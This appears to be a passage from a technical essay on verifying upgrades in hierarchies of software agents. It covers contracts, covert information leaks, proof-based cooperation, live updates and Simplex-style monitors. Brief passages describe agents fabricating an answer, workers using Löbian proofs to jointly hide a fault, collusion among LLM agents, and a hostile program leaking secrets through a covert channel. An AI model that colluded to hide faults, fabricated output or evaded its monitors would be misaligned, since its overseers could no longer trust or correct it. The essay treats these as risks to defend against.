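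*Artificial Organisations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an organisation whose system enforced differences in access to information, for example between the agents that verified work and those that evaluated it. Given an impossible literature review, the group first tried to fabricate an answer. Over five rounds it moved towards refusing the task and proposing alternatives, although no agent had an instruction or individual incentive to do so. The result comes from one task, and the agents did not rewrite themselves. A worker that could change its own access rights could remove the separation the result depends on.

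## When separately verified changes are correct together

The planner still has to decide whether to approve the two 55 kW upgrades from the power example. Each proposal includes a valid proof that the facility will stay within its 100 kW limit.

| A's version | B's version | Total draw | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 45 kW | Old, 45 kW | 90 kW | Yes |
| New, 55 kW | Old, 45 kW | 100 kW | Yes |
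| Old, 45 kW | New, 55 kW | 100 kW | Yes |
| New, 55 kW | New, 55 kW | 110 kW | No |

A's proof uses the axiom that B draws 45 kW, and B's proof uses the axiom that A draws 45 kW. Both axioms are true when the planner checks the proofs. If the planner then installs both upgrades, each upgrade makes the axiom in the other's proof false, and the facility draws 110 kW, a case that neither proof covers.

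The planner could handle the proposals one at a time. After installing A's upgrade, it would correct its axiom about A, re-check B's proof and find that the proof now fails. This is safe, but the spare power goes to whichever worker applies first, and after every change the planner has to re-check each proof that mentions the changed worker. To determine in advance which versions are safe together, the planner would have to check every combination. With 100 possible versions of each worker, two workers have 10,000 combinations and three have a million.

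### Contracts

A contract avoids this by fixing what each worker may assume about the others, whatever versions they run. Computer scientists call the method assume-guarantee reasoning. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) write {f} M {h} for the claim that program M satisfies h if its surroundings satisfy f. A typical rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. {f} M<sub>1</sub> {h}
2. {h} M<sub>2</sub> {g}
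3. Therefore {f} M<sub>1</sub> ∥ M<sub>2</sub> {g}, where M<sub>1</sub> ∥ M<sub>2</sub> is the two programs running together.

In the facility, M<sub>1</sub> could be B and M<sub>2</sub> could be A. Let f be "the room stays below 30 °C", which B's power limiter requires. Let h be "B never draws more than 50 kW" and g be "the total never exceeds 100 kW". If B keeps to 50 kW in a cool room, and A keeps the total within 100 kW whenever B keeps to 50 kW, then the total stays within 100 kW in a cool room, and nobody has to analyse the two programs together. Namjoshi and Trefler caution that finding a suitable h can be very difficult, although here the planner only has to choose a number.

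Suppose the planner requires each worker to guarantee a draw of at most 50 kW. It proves once that the two together then draw at most 100 kW. After that, it can accept any version of A that provably stays within 50 kW, without checking B. With 100 versions of each worker, it needs at most 200 checks instead of 10,000. The workers don't have to share a goal either. A might prefer to draw more than 50 kW, but the gate checks only whether A's program can.

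However, the planner now refuses both upgrades, even though installing one of them would be safe. A can't have its 55 kW version while B stays at 45 kW, because B's contract entitles it to 50 kW at any time. The facility keeps drawing 90 kW and leaves 10 kW unused.

Other fixed limits would waste less power, but none permits all three safe arrangements in the table. The workers choose their versions independently, so each needs its own list of permitted draws, and every combination of entries from the two lists has to be safe. If A's list is 45 or 55 kW, B's can contain only 45 kW, so letting A upgrade rules out upgrading B instead, and vice versa. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction for agents that learn by trial and error. A shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, gives each agent a list of allowed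 actions, and every combination of actions from those lists must be safe for the group.

Contracts also work across several levels. The site controller can treat the whole facility as one component that guarantees a draw of at most 100 kW, without knowing how the planner divides the power. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes this nesting for AI agents. Two modules combine into a larger one that offers a guarantee in the same form, so it can be combined again. Each combination still needs its own check that the parts are compatible. The structure also records which proofs depend on which conditions. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for example, engineers can find the contracts whose proofs depend on that policy. The planner could use such a record to find the proofs that a new power supply would affect.

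### Sharing the spare power

The planner could recover the lost 10 kW with a permit. Each worker guarantees that it will draw at most 45 kW, or at most 55 kW while it holds the permit, and the planner guarantees that only one worker holds it at a time. This allows all three safe rows of the table. The upgrades must also be able to run at 45 kW, and the planner must not reissue the permit until the previous holder has confirmed that it has slowed down. If a worker loses contact while holding the permit, the other has to stay at or below 45 kW.

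A rule that each worker must read 45 kW on the other's meter before speeding up can still let both speed up. Suppose A reads B's meter at noon, finds 45 kW, and speeds up two seconds later. If B reads A's meter one second after noon, it also finds 45 kW and speeds up. Both workers followed the rule, and the total is 110 kW.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains how to divide a proof between components, using an example in which reading before acting does work. Two processes compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. One replaces a with a − b whenever a is larger, and the other replaces b with b − a whenever b is larger. Starting from 12 and 8, they reach 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, where they stop with the answer. Now suppose the first process must copy b before comparing and subtracting. It might subtract the wrong amount if b changed between the copy and the subtraction,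 but this doesn't happen because the other process never changes b while a is larger. Each process therefore guarantees what the other assumes. The workers' rule provides no such guarantee, since both workers may speed up when both are at 45 kW.

### When two promises depend on each other

In the two-premise rule, A relied on B but B did not rely on A. Real components often rely on each other. Suppose each worker's limiter works only while the voltage is stable, and each worker can disturb the other's voltage by drawing more than 50 kW. Each worker can then promise to keep to 50 kW only on the condition that the other does too. The kind of promise determines whether the planner can conclude that both will keep to 50 kW.

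Abadi and Lamport explain this with two small processes. One controls a variable c and repeatedly sets it to the current value of d. The other controls d and repeatedly sets it to the current value of c. Both variables start at 0.

In the first case, one process promises that c will always be 0, and the other promises that d will always be 0. Each process keeps its promise if the other does, and when they run together, both variables do stay at 0.

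In the second case, each process guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1. If d eventually becomes 1 and stays 1, the first process will copy it, so c will eventually be 1 too. The first process could miss a 1 that appears only briefly, so one can strengthen both guarantees to say that the variable will eventually become 1 and then stay 1. Each process still meets its guarantee if the other does. But when they run together, each copies the other's 0 forever, so neither variable ever becomes 1.

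The promise about 0 is a safety property, so a process can break it only by taking a step at a specific time. The first process to break its promise would do so while the other was still keeping its own, which the first process's contract rules out. The same argument works for the power limit by induction over time. Both workers start at 45 kW. If both have kept to 50 kW up to some moment, both limiters have had a stable voltage, so both workers keep to 50 kW at the next moment. The argument does not cover the promise about 1, which is a liveness property. Processes break such promises through what Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", so there is no first moment at which a process breaks the promise.

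### Conditions for a sound circular argument

Even for safety properties, the contracts need careful wording. Suppose each worker assumes that the total draw never exceeds 100 kW and guarantees the same thing. If the contract only means "if the assumption is true, so is the guarantee", every program satisfies it, including a worker with no limiter. The planner could verify both contracts and the total draw could still reach 200 kW.

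Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, give a definition that prevents this. For every n, if the surroundings have satisfied the assumption for the first n states, the component must satisfy its guarantee for the first n + 1. The guarantee must also hold for the whole run if the assumption does, which matters when the guarantee contains a liveness property. A worker without a limiter fails this test because it can push the total over 100 kW immediately after a state in which the total was within the limit. Abadi and Lamport also advise that a guarantee should describe only what the component itself does, so A can't guarantee the total, because part of it belongs to B.

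Their Composition Theorem then gives the planner a list of conditions to check. Suppose component i has assumption E<sub>i</sub> and guarantee M<sub>i</sub>, and the planner wants the whole system to guarantee M under an outside assumption E, such as a working mains supply.

1. If E and all the guarantees M<sub>i</sub> have held so far, every assumption E<sub>i</sub> has held so far.
2. If all the M<sub>i</sub> have held so far, M has held for as long as E did and for one step more.
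3. Over a whole run, E and all the M<sub>i</sub> together imply M.

If all three items are true and each component satisfies its own contract, the system satisfies the contract made up of E and M. For the power limit, every item reduces to 50 + 50 = 100. None of the items depends on the workers' code, so the planner doesn't have to recheck them when a worker changes, as long as the contracts stay the same.

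Abadi and Lamport credit Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy with the first theorem they know of that handles circular assumptions about safety properties, in this case for processes that exchange messages. Namjoshi and Trefler base one of their rules on a circular rule that Kenneth McMillan published in 1999. In these rules, a promise about one moment can depend on the other component's promises about earlier moments, so induction over time can prove all the promises. But Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) warn that mutually dependent assumptions and guarantees are a known source of unsound arguments.

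Proving liveness promises requires induction on something else, such as a batch number. Suppose A finishes batch 1 without help, B finishes each batch once A has finished it, and A finishes each later batch once B has finished the one before. Then A and B eventually finish every batch. The processes that copy each other's 0 have no equivalent of batch 1, because neither changes its value until the other does.

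A deadline also prevents the mistake. Suppose the contracts require c and d to each equal 1 in at least one of the first 100 states. After 99 states, neither contract can have been broken, because c and d could still equal 1 in the 100th. Under the one-step rule, the first process must therefore make c equal 1 within 100 states, even if d has been 0 throughout. A process that only copies d can't do this, so it fails its contract and the planner's gate rejects it.

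By 1994, Abadi and Lamport had applied their theorem only to toy examples. They noted that engineers usually verify one particular system at a time, which does not require contracts general enough for reuse. Lamport was more sceptical in a later paper, *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. Splitting a proof into parts adds work if the parts never change, but the facility's workers change often, and the planner cannot list their future versions. A contract lets the planner prove something about those versions before they exist.

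### Properties that no single run can show

The theorems above apply to properties of individual runs. A record of one run, called a trace, either contains a total above 100 kW or doesn't, and the system is safe if none of its possible traces contains one. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies requirements that only make sense for the whole set of possible traces. One example is a mean response time of less than a second over all runs. A single slow run might be acceptable if such runs are rare, so it can't be judged without knowing about the others. Confidentiality also requires comparing runs, because an output reveals a secret only if a different secret would have changed the output or made it less likely.

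An upgraded worker can violate these requirements even if it only does things the old version could have done. Supervisors might otherwise rely on that restriction, since an upgrade that adds no new traces keeps every safety and liveness property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, choosing freely each time. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so an observer can't deduce h. An upgraded version that always outputs h adds no new behaviour but reveals the secret every time. It would also pass Lu's test that a successor can produce only records its predecessor could have produced.

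Secure components can also become insecure when connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, retells an example by Daryl McCullough. A component receives secret messages and sends out one secret message for each. Anyone may send it a public "cancel" request. After a while the component passes the request on, and if no secret message is waiting at that moment, it may, but need not, publish the notice "nothing to cancel". A second component works the same way, except that it does not pass the request on and decides whether to publish its notice as soon as the request arrives.

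Each component on its own has the property McCullough called generalized noninterference, which means that whatever the public sees is compatible with any secret input. A notice shows that no message is waiting, but any number of messages might already have come in and gone out. A component can also give no notice, whatever its secret input.

When the components are connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other, a secret message from a user circulates forever. If the cancel request passes between the components instantly, the message must be waiting in one of them at that moment, and that component can't publish a notice. Anyone who sees both notices therefore knows that no user has sent a secret message.

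McLean calculates the probabilities by assuming that a component with nothing waiting publishes its notice half the time and that a circulating message is equally likely to be in either component.

| Notices published | No secret message | Secret message |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| First component only | 25% | 25% |
| Second component only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

A hostile program with access to the secrets could use this difference to signal to the outside, by sending a secret message for a 1 and blocking all secret messages for a 0. McLean gives the channel's capacity as about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the probabilities in the table give 0.16. At that rate, one bit takes about six cancel requests. A single component might leak a little on its own if the hostile program could flood it with messages. But if each component is fast enough to clear its messages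 immediately, neither leaks anything on its own, while the pair together still does.

The cause is feedback. McLean shows that generalized noninterference still holds when components are connected in a one-way chain. Zakinthinos and Lee (1996), in *How and why feedback composition fails*, prove that only feedback connections can break it. A hierarchy can hardly avoid feedback, since a planner sends jobs to its workers and the workers send results back.

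The planner can instead require a stronger property that does survive feedback. McCullough proposed one called restrictiveness, described in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). McLean's alternative, separability, requires every possible sequence of secret events to be compatible with every possible sequence of public ones. It is simpler but rules out some harmless systems, such as one that copies public events into a secret log. In *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997), Zakinthinos and Lee define a property that permits such a log, and prove that the property survives composition and that anything weaker lets some information through. They consider only which events are possible, so a system with this property may still leak information through how likely those events are.

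The choice of property matters for ordinary software too. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that combining programs can break the condition that several practical tools, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, enforce. That condition ignores what an observer might learn from a program getting stuck. Suppose worker A publishes "1" if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise gets stuck, while worker B publishes "0" if the bit is 0 and otherwise gets stuck. Each satisfies the condition alone, because the only difference an observer could notice is whether the worker gets stuck. When both run, one of them always publishes the secret bit.

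### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Two processes can fulfil mutual promises about the future if they act on proofs instead of copying each other. Suppose the process that controls c searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that d will eventually be 1, and sets c to 1 if it finds one. The process that controls d searches for a PA proof that c will eventually be 1, and sets d to 1 if it finds one. Let C be the statement that c eventually becomes 1, and D the same statement about d. As before, Prov(φ) means that PA proves φ.

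1. From the programs' code, PA proves that C is true exactly when Prov(D) is, and that D is true exactly when Prov(C) is.
2. Suppose Prov(C and D). Then Prov(C) and Prov(D).
3. By line 1, C and D are both true.
4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3, so PA proves Prov(C and D) → (C and D).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C and D.
6. Both searches eventually find their proofs, and both processes set their variables to 1.

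*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) applies this reasoning to a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, now known as FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. By the argument above, two FairBots cooperate with each other.

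*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation and assumes a sound proof system for the last step. That step follows from FairBot's code alone, because FairBot cooperates if it finds the proof, whether or not the system is sound. A reliable proof system matters more for protecting FairBot from exploitation, since an inconsistent one would prove that every opponent cooperates, including a program that always defects.

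A simpler program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that this is fragile because adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect. FairBot can cooperate with a program written differently if it can prove that the program will cooperate, which is useful when programs keep changing. Critch also proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only search proofs up to a fixed length. Two FairBots with this limit still cooperate if it is large enough.

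The programs don't need to use the same proof system. Suppose a worker searches for proofs in PA and the planner searches in PA<sub>1</sub>, which includes PA. PA<sub>1</sub> proves everything PA proves, and PA can prove that it does, so Step 3 and the rest of the argument still work. The two levels can make a mutual promise of this kind even though the worker can't trust everything the planner's system proves.

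This does not make other circular proofs sound. Step 4 works only because the programs are written so that a proof causes the event it is about. If the processes merely copy each other, PA proves that C is true exactly when D is, but a proof of C does not make either process do anything. Likewise, a power supply that wastes 10 kW will go on wasting it whatever PA proves. PA could infer "the total stays within 100 kW" from "PA proves that the total stays within 100 kW" only if it already had a proof of the limit.

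Line 1 also has to stay true. If the first process is allowed to rewrite itself before it finds its proof, the code described in the PA argument may no longer be running. The planner would need a proof that every later version keeps the same rule. It should also consider that workers could cooperate to hide a fault. If each of two workers hides a fault exactly when it can prove that the other will, then by the same argument both would hide it.

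### Contracts for language-model agents

Contracts for language-model agents are at an early stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no general method for verifying an arbitrary arrangement of agents by verifying its parts. Groups of agents can fail in ways that no single agent does, for example by confusing their roles or colluding. Assume-guarantee contracts are standard for concurrent programs, but the survey lists adapting them to agents whose outputs vary from run to run as an open challenge.

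One approach applies the contract to the agent's actions rather than the model itself. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which monitors the sequence of calls an agent makes to outside tools. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the agent guarantees that its refunds stay within the authorised limit. During a run, the contract's status is "active" as long as neither the assumption nor the guarantee has definitely failed. If the guarantee is that every request eventually gets a response, the status can stay active forever while a customer waits, because a response could always come later. A deadline would let the monitor report a failure.

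*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* permits circular assumptions, so each agent may rely on all the others meeting their obligations. It restricts those obligations to safety properties, for which the argument about the first violation works.

If an agent is reliable only most of the time, its contract can state the probability that the agent will keep it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) is a position paper in favour of this approach. The induction over time still works, but the risk grows with every step. Suppose each worker has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its contract in the next second, provided both have kept theirs so far. The chance that at least one breaks its contract within a day can then be as high as about 16%. A small verified limiter outside the model is therefore a better basis for a fixed limit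 than a probabilistic contract.

Language models can also help to write contracts for ordinary code. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), agents work with a bounded model checker, a program that examines every possible run up to a fixed length. Each function has a contract, so the checker can examine functions separately. If it reports a failure that could not occur in practice, the system refines the contract and passes the change to related functions. In tests on standard benchmarks, mature software libraries and code written by language models, the system found confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including some in real device drivers that a checker analysing the whole program at once could not reach. The agents' suggestions don't have to be reliable, because the checker verifies whether the code meets each contract, though only for runs up to the chosen length.

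## Installing a verified change without stopping the system

After the planner approves a new version of worker A, it still has to replace a running program that may be in the middle of dozens of jobs. Even if both versions are correct, switching from one to the other can cause the facility to fail.

For example, each worker might keep a counter of its jobs, which the planner reads to measure total work. Worker A's old version counts each job on accepting it, and the new version counts each job on finishing it. Used alone, either version counts every job once. But if the planner switches versions while 30 jobs are in progress, A counts those 30 jobs twice. A proof that the new version counts correctly from a fresh start does not cover this case.

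Shen and Bazzi (2015), in *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates*, call such a run a hybrid execution. The old program performs the first part and the new program performs the rest. Between them, a state mapping converts the old program's internal state and position in the code into a state and position in the new program. Here, the mapping should subtract 30 from the counter. It can't change files or settings outside the program, or take back output the old version has already sent.

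A program's state doesn't always contain the information needed to tell whether an update is safe. An, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update*, describe a client that gets a token from an authentication service and passes it to a server. The server asks the service to verify the token before it returns any data. A new version of the service uses stronger encryption and can't verify old tokens. If an operator replaces the service after it issues a token but before it verifies that token, the server waits forever. Each version of the service has only one state, so the state mapping is trivial and looks safe, but the service keeps no record that a client still holds an old token.

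The client and server pass through six states together, and the replacement is safe in four of them. An and colleagues therefore generate a monitor from models of the program, its environment and the requirements. The monitor starts when an update arrives and allows the replacement only when no token is waiting for verification.

### The steps of a live update

To replace a program while the system runs, the supervisor has to:

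1. Load the new code beside the old version, which keeps working.
2. Wait for a moment when the old version isn't doing anything that the new version could not continue.
3. Translate the old version's state into the form that the new version expects.
4. Send new requests to the new version.
5. Remove the old version once nothing uses it.

*Increasing system availability through on-line software version change* (Gupta and Jalote, 1993) describes a method that starts the new version as a second process. When conditions are right, the method transfers the old process's state and control to the new one.

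Running two versions side by side uses extra resources, so the installation itself can break a system property. If A's old version draws 45 kW and the new one draws 10 kW while it starts up, A draws 55 kW, which exceeds the 50 kW in its contract even though neither version would do so alone. The proof that A keeps to 50 kW has to cover the period when both versions are running.

Erlang, a programming language Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has built-in support for live updates. Before release R16 of OTP, its standard system, loading a module (a file of related functions) halted everything else in the virtual machine that runs the code. Erlang/OTP's *Non-blocking code loading* explains how later releases avoid this. An ordinary process prepares the module while the others continue. Running code finds functions through a set of tables, so the loader copies these tables and adds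 the new module to the copy. Once every part of the virtual machine can safely change over, a single write to memory makes the copy active, so no process ever uses a half-loaded module. Different processor cores may switch to the new tables at slightly different times, but a process that receives a message triggered by new code will have access to the new code too.

Loading the new code makes it available without moving existing processes into it. According to Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Reference Manual*, a module can have a "current" and an "old" version, and processes can run both at once. A process moves from old to current code only when it makes a fully qualified call, which names the module as well as the function. In the manual's example, a process waits for messages in a function called *loop*, and after an ordinary message it calls *loop()*, which keeps it in the same version. After the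 message *code_switch* it calls *m:loop()*, which takes it to the current version of module *m*. The process therefore changes version only between messages. The function in this example has no data to carry over, but worker A would have to convert its list of unfinished jobs and pass it in the call.

Erlang keeps at most two versions of a module. When a third arrives, the system removes the oldest and terminates any process still running it. If some of A's jobs take an hour and the planner installs an upgrade every 20 minutes, the second upgrade will kill any jobs still running from before the first. To avoid this, the planner would have to delay the second upgrade until those jobs finish.

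A module can also name a function to run when it loads. If the function fails, the previous version stays current. Before OTP 19, the previous version became old even if the function failed, so a failed update could leave the system with no working version that other code could reach.

Mistakes in translating the state can be subtle. In another example from An and colleagues, a client's new version adds a logging step after its call to the server. Suppose a client has a token but has not yet made its call. If the state mapping puts the new version just after the call, the client logs a request it never sent and waits forever for a reply. In *Mutatis Mutandis* (2007), programmers who change how a program represents a type of data supply a function that converts the existing values. The paper also requires that different parts of the program never expect different representations at the same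 time.

### When an online change is valid

*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) gives a general definition of a valid change. A state of the new program is reachable if the program could get there from a normal start. A change is valid if, after the switch, the new program is certain to enter a reachable state eventually. Before then, it may pass through states that no normal run would produce.

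Gupta and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a change is valid. A contrived example shows the link to the halting problem. For any program M, A's new version can include a routine that it never enters in normal operation. The state mapping starts the new version inside this routine, which runs M and then, if M halts, restarts A normally. The change is valid exactly when M halts, so a program that could decide validity could also solve the halting problem.

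The practical response is again to restrict which changes are allowed. Gupta and colleagues develop sufficient conditions for a change to be valid when the program is written in a procedural language, in which procedures call one another. Some valid changes don't meet these conditions.

Live-update systems often use a simple check called activeness safety, which forbids changes to any function that has started and not yet returned. An alternative, con-freeness safety, allows some of these changes if the remaining old code won't use changed data in the wrong form. Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues test both checks in *A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions*. Neither check rules out A's counting error, because the update happens after the function that accepts a job has returned and before the one that finishes it has started, so it doesn't change any active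 function.

The change that causes the counting error also satisfies the definition of validity. After the switch, A's counter might read 130 when A has finished only 100 jobs and has 30 in progress. The new version could have reached the same internal state by finishing 130 jobs, so the change is valid. The definition requires only that the new version could have reached the state, not that the state matches what actually happened.

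Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012), in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, criticise the definition with the example of the file server vsftpd. Version 1.1.2 introduced a limit on connections from one host. Suppose a host is already over the limit when the update takes place and keeps its connections open indefinitely. The server then never enters a reachable state of the new version, so the change is invalid under the definition, even though users would want the server to keep those connections and an update that cut off every user would be valid.

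They propose writing down what clients should experience instead. For a database, one requirement might be that a value a client stores is still there when the client looks it up later, even if an update happens in between. A tool then merges the old program and the update into one program, which can switch versions at any permitted point. Ordinary verification software can analyse the merged program as if it were a single version. The planner could use this method to check that every job a customer submitted before the switch is still in A's queue afterwards.

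Hayden and colleagues tested the method on small example programs and on updates covering six releases of Redis, a widely used database. Checking a merged program took about four times as long as checking one version. The tools found faults in the code that translated the state, including some the researchers had introduced by accident. One tool could analyse every program, often in less than a minute, but it did not explore every possible run. The other gave stronger assurance but could verify only small examples, many but not all of them, and none of the Redis updates. The method covers programs that do one thing at a time, so it would need an extension to handle several agents running together.

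Shen and Bazzi require the new version of a program to accept every input that the old one accepted and, apart from bug fixes, to give the same output for it. But if a bug has already made the old version produce a wrong output, the complete run can't satisfy the corrected specification, whatever the new version does. A fix for a crash is easier, because until the program crashes, the run can still satisfy the corrected specification. In the real programs that Shen and Bazzi studied, the kinds of backward-compatible change they could define precisely made up an average of 32% of all changes.

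### Pausing only the affected part

A supervisor that doesn't understand the inner workings of A can still use its pattern of communication to find a safe moment. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, give rules for changing a system that don't depend on the state of the application. Their main condition, quiescence, concerns transactions, which are exchanges of messages that complete a task. A component is quiescent when:

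- it is not in the middle of a transaction that it started;
- it will not start a new one;
- it is not serving a transaction that another component started;
- no other component has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it.

A component that meets the first two conditions is passive, but it still answers requests. To make A quiescent, the system makes A passive, along with every component that could start a transaction involving A, and then waits for the existing transactions to finish. Only the part of the system connected to A pauses, and the other components keep working.

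In a hierarchy, however, the part that has to become passive may be large. The planner starts a transaction with A whenever it sends A a job, so it has to become passive too. It then can't start transactions with anyone, so B also stops receiving jobs. To replace the planner, the system would have to make every worker that might ask the planner for something passive.

Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, tranquility, in 2007. A component must still have no unfinished transactions of its own and must not start new ones. Other components' transactions may continue, but the component must be idle at the moment of replacement, and no neighbour may be in a transaction that has already used it and might use it again. The planner can therefore keep sending jobs to B, and any job it sends to A during the replacement waits in a queue.

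Suppose transactions last up to 20 seconds and replacing A takes 2 seconds. With quiescence, the planner can't start transactions for up to 22 seconds, whereas with tranquility only requests to A wait, for about 2 seconds. But if enough long transactions overlap, A might always be in the middle of one, leaving no moment to replace it, and the planner would have to fall back on quiescence.

Tranquility can also miss indirect connections. In the token example, the client calls the authentication service only once, so the service appears to have finished its part, but the server calls it later to verify the token. If each component knows only about the requests it makes itself, tranquility permits replacing the service between those two calls. A stricter rule, version consistency, requires every transaction to run as if only one version existed. The old service would then stay available until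 the server had verified the last old token.

Any live-update system also adds some overhead between updates. In *Practical Dynamic Software Updating*, Neamtiu (2008) tested one such system, Ginseng, with updates from 10 months to 4 years of software releases and found its overhead "detectable, but modest".

### Letting a verified program take over

The planner may still be able to run a new version safely even if nobody can verify it. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, unverified program with a simple, verified one that can take over. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change control software while the system is running. Lui Sha generalized the idea in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001).

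*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have verified a slow program, BubbleSort, but can't verify a faster one, ComplexFastSort. They run the two in separate virtual machines. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or alter any. A verified routine then checks that the list is in order, which takes one pass. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or misses its deadline, BubbleSort sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct even if the fast program always fails. The longest possible wait is the deadline plus the time for the check and BubbleSort.

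When a machine acts on the world, it may be impossible to tell whether each command is the best one or even the right one. Simplex rejects only commands that might put the machine in a state from which the simple program could not recover.

Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

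Engineers therefore have to prove things about the switch and the simple program, but not about the unverified one:

- Faults in the unverified program can't damage the monitor or the simple program.
- The simple program always gets control in time.
- The simple program works correctly once it has control.

None of these claims is about whether the new version is an improvement, so the planner avoids the problem that Moser and colleagues proved unsolvable for a general gate. The planner can let A's upgrade run under supervision and test statistically whether the upgrade is faster.

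A's previous version is a natural choice for the simple program if someone has already verified it. But it must be able to continue from whatever state the new version leaves behind, and the new version may store jobs in a format that the old one can't read. Switching back therefore requires a second state mapping, from the new version's state to the old one's.

### When the monitor has to act

The monitor can't wait until the facility reaches its 100 kW limit, because the draw continues to rise while the monitor reacts. Suppose both workers are running unverified versions, each of which can increase its draw by up to 1 kW per second. Measuring the total and switching to the verified versions takes 3 seconds altogether. In that time, the total can rise by

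2 workers × 1 kW per second × 3 seconds = 6 kW

The monitor must therefore begin the switch when the total reaches 100 − 6 = 94 kW. If both workers keep increasing their draw as fast as they can, the total reaches 100 kW just as the verified versions take over, and never exceeds it.

More generally, if the limit is L, each of n workers can increase its draw at a rate r, and the whole reaction takes d seconds, the threshold is L − nrd. Meter error lowers the threshold further. If the meter can read 1 kW too low, the monitor would have to act at a reading of 93 kW.

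| Reaction time | Possible rise | Monitor acts at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 kW | 98 kW |
| 3 seconds | 6 kW | 94 kW |
| 5 seconds | 10 kW | 90 kW |

With a reaction time of 5 seconds, the monitor is useless here, because the facility already draws 90 kW in normal operation. The reaction time has to include everything that happens before the draw stops rising, such as translating A's state for the old version.

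Even with a 3-second reaction time, running unverified versions of both workers makes the last 6 kW unavailable for normal work, because the monitor must act at 94 kW. That monitor would immediately stop the permit arrangement, in which the total reaches exactly 100 kW. If only A is unverified and B stays at or below a proven 45 kW, only A's draw can rise unexpectedly, so the margin falls from 6 kW to 3 kW.

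The calculation also depends on the limit of 1 kW per second. If A's new version can jump by 10 kW at once, the total can go from 93 to 103 kW before the monitor detects a problem. The planner can't infer this limit from the past behaviour of an unverified program, so someone has to prove it or build it into the power supply.

### What a handover cannot repair

Power use suits this method because a meter can measure it, it rises at a limited rate, and it falls again when a worker slows down. Many other harms lack these properties. If A deletes a customer's only copy of a file, sends a payment or publishes a password, the old version can't undo that after taking over.

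The monitor must decide whether to allow actions like these before they happen. This is possible if a simple rule can identify the dangerous ones, such as payments above a fixed amount. Deciding whether an email will mislead its reader is much harder, because there is no way to calculate the state that sending it will lead to.

Other faults stay hidden for too long. If the upgrade slowly corrupts a database, the monitor may not detect the damage for a week. The old version then takes over and works correctly, but on corrupted data. Backups would help only if the planner kept one from before the fault began, and restoring it would lose a week of good work.

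There may also be no simple program that can take over. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers, which has to be safe even though no one can verify the patient's behaviour. The pump can presumably refuse an extra dose, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a second controller that can fly it. If A's job is to write software for customers, nobody has a small verified program that could do it instead. The only safe fallback might be to stop accepting jobs, which would satisfy the power limit but not the requirement that every job eventually finishes.

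A fallback can cause this problem even when it works perfectly. If A's upgrade crosses the threshold every minute, the facility may spend most of its time switching between versions. The planner could withdraw the upgrade after a fixed number of handovers and give each job a deadline that the old version can meet.

### Approvals that go out of date

The old version keeps working while the planner checks the new one, so the planner verifies an upgrade against one state and installs it in another. A Gödel machine deals with this by proving its theorem about a future moment t<sub>1</sub>, but the planner usually can't predict what the facility will be doing then.

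The planner can ask for a proof that covers a range of states. For example, A might prove that the state mapping works whenever there are at most 1,000 unfinished jobs. The planner approves the upgrade on that condition and counts the jobs just before installation. If there are 1,200, it delays the installation.

The final check and the switch must be a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, 200 more jobs could arrive between the count and the switch. Erlang's loader is designed to let several processes prepare modules in parallel, but only one at a time may make its module active. The planner could likewise examine many upgrades at once and install them one by one, with a short final check each time.

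Numbering the facility's configurations is a simple way to detect outdated approvals. If the planner verifies A's upgrade against configuration 17, the installer accepts the approval only while the number is still 17. Any change to B raises the number to 18, and the planner has to repeat the check.

This is safe but may be slow. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and other changes arrive at random, one every five minutes on average. The chance that none arrives during the check is e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%, so the planner would have to repeat most of its checks. With contracts, the number has to change only when a contract changes. Facts about the current state, such as the length of A's queue, still need the final check.

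### The order of updates across levels

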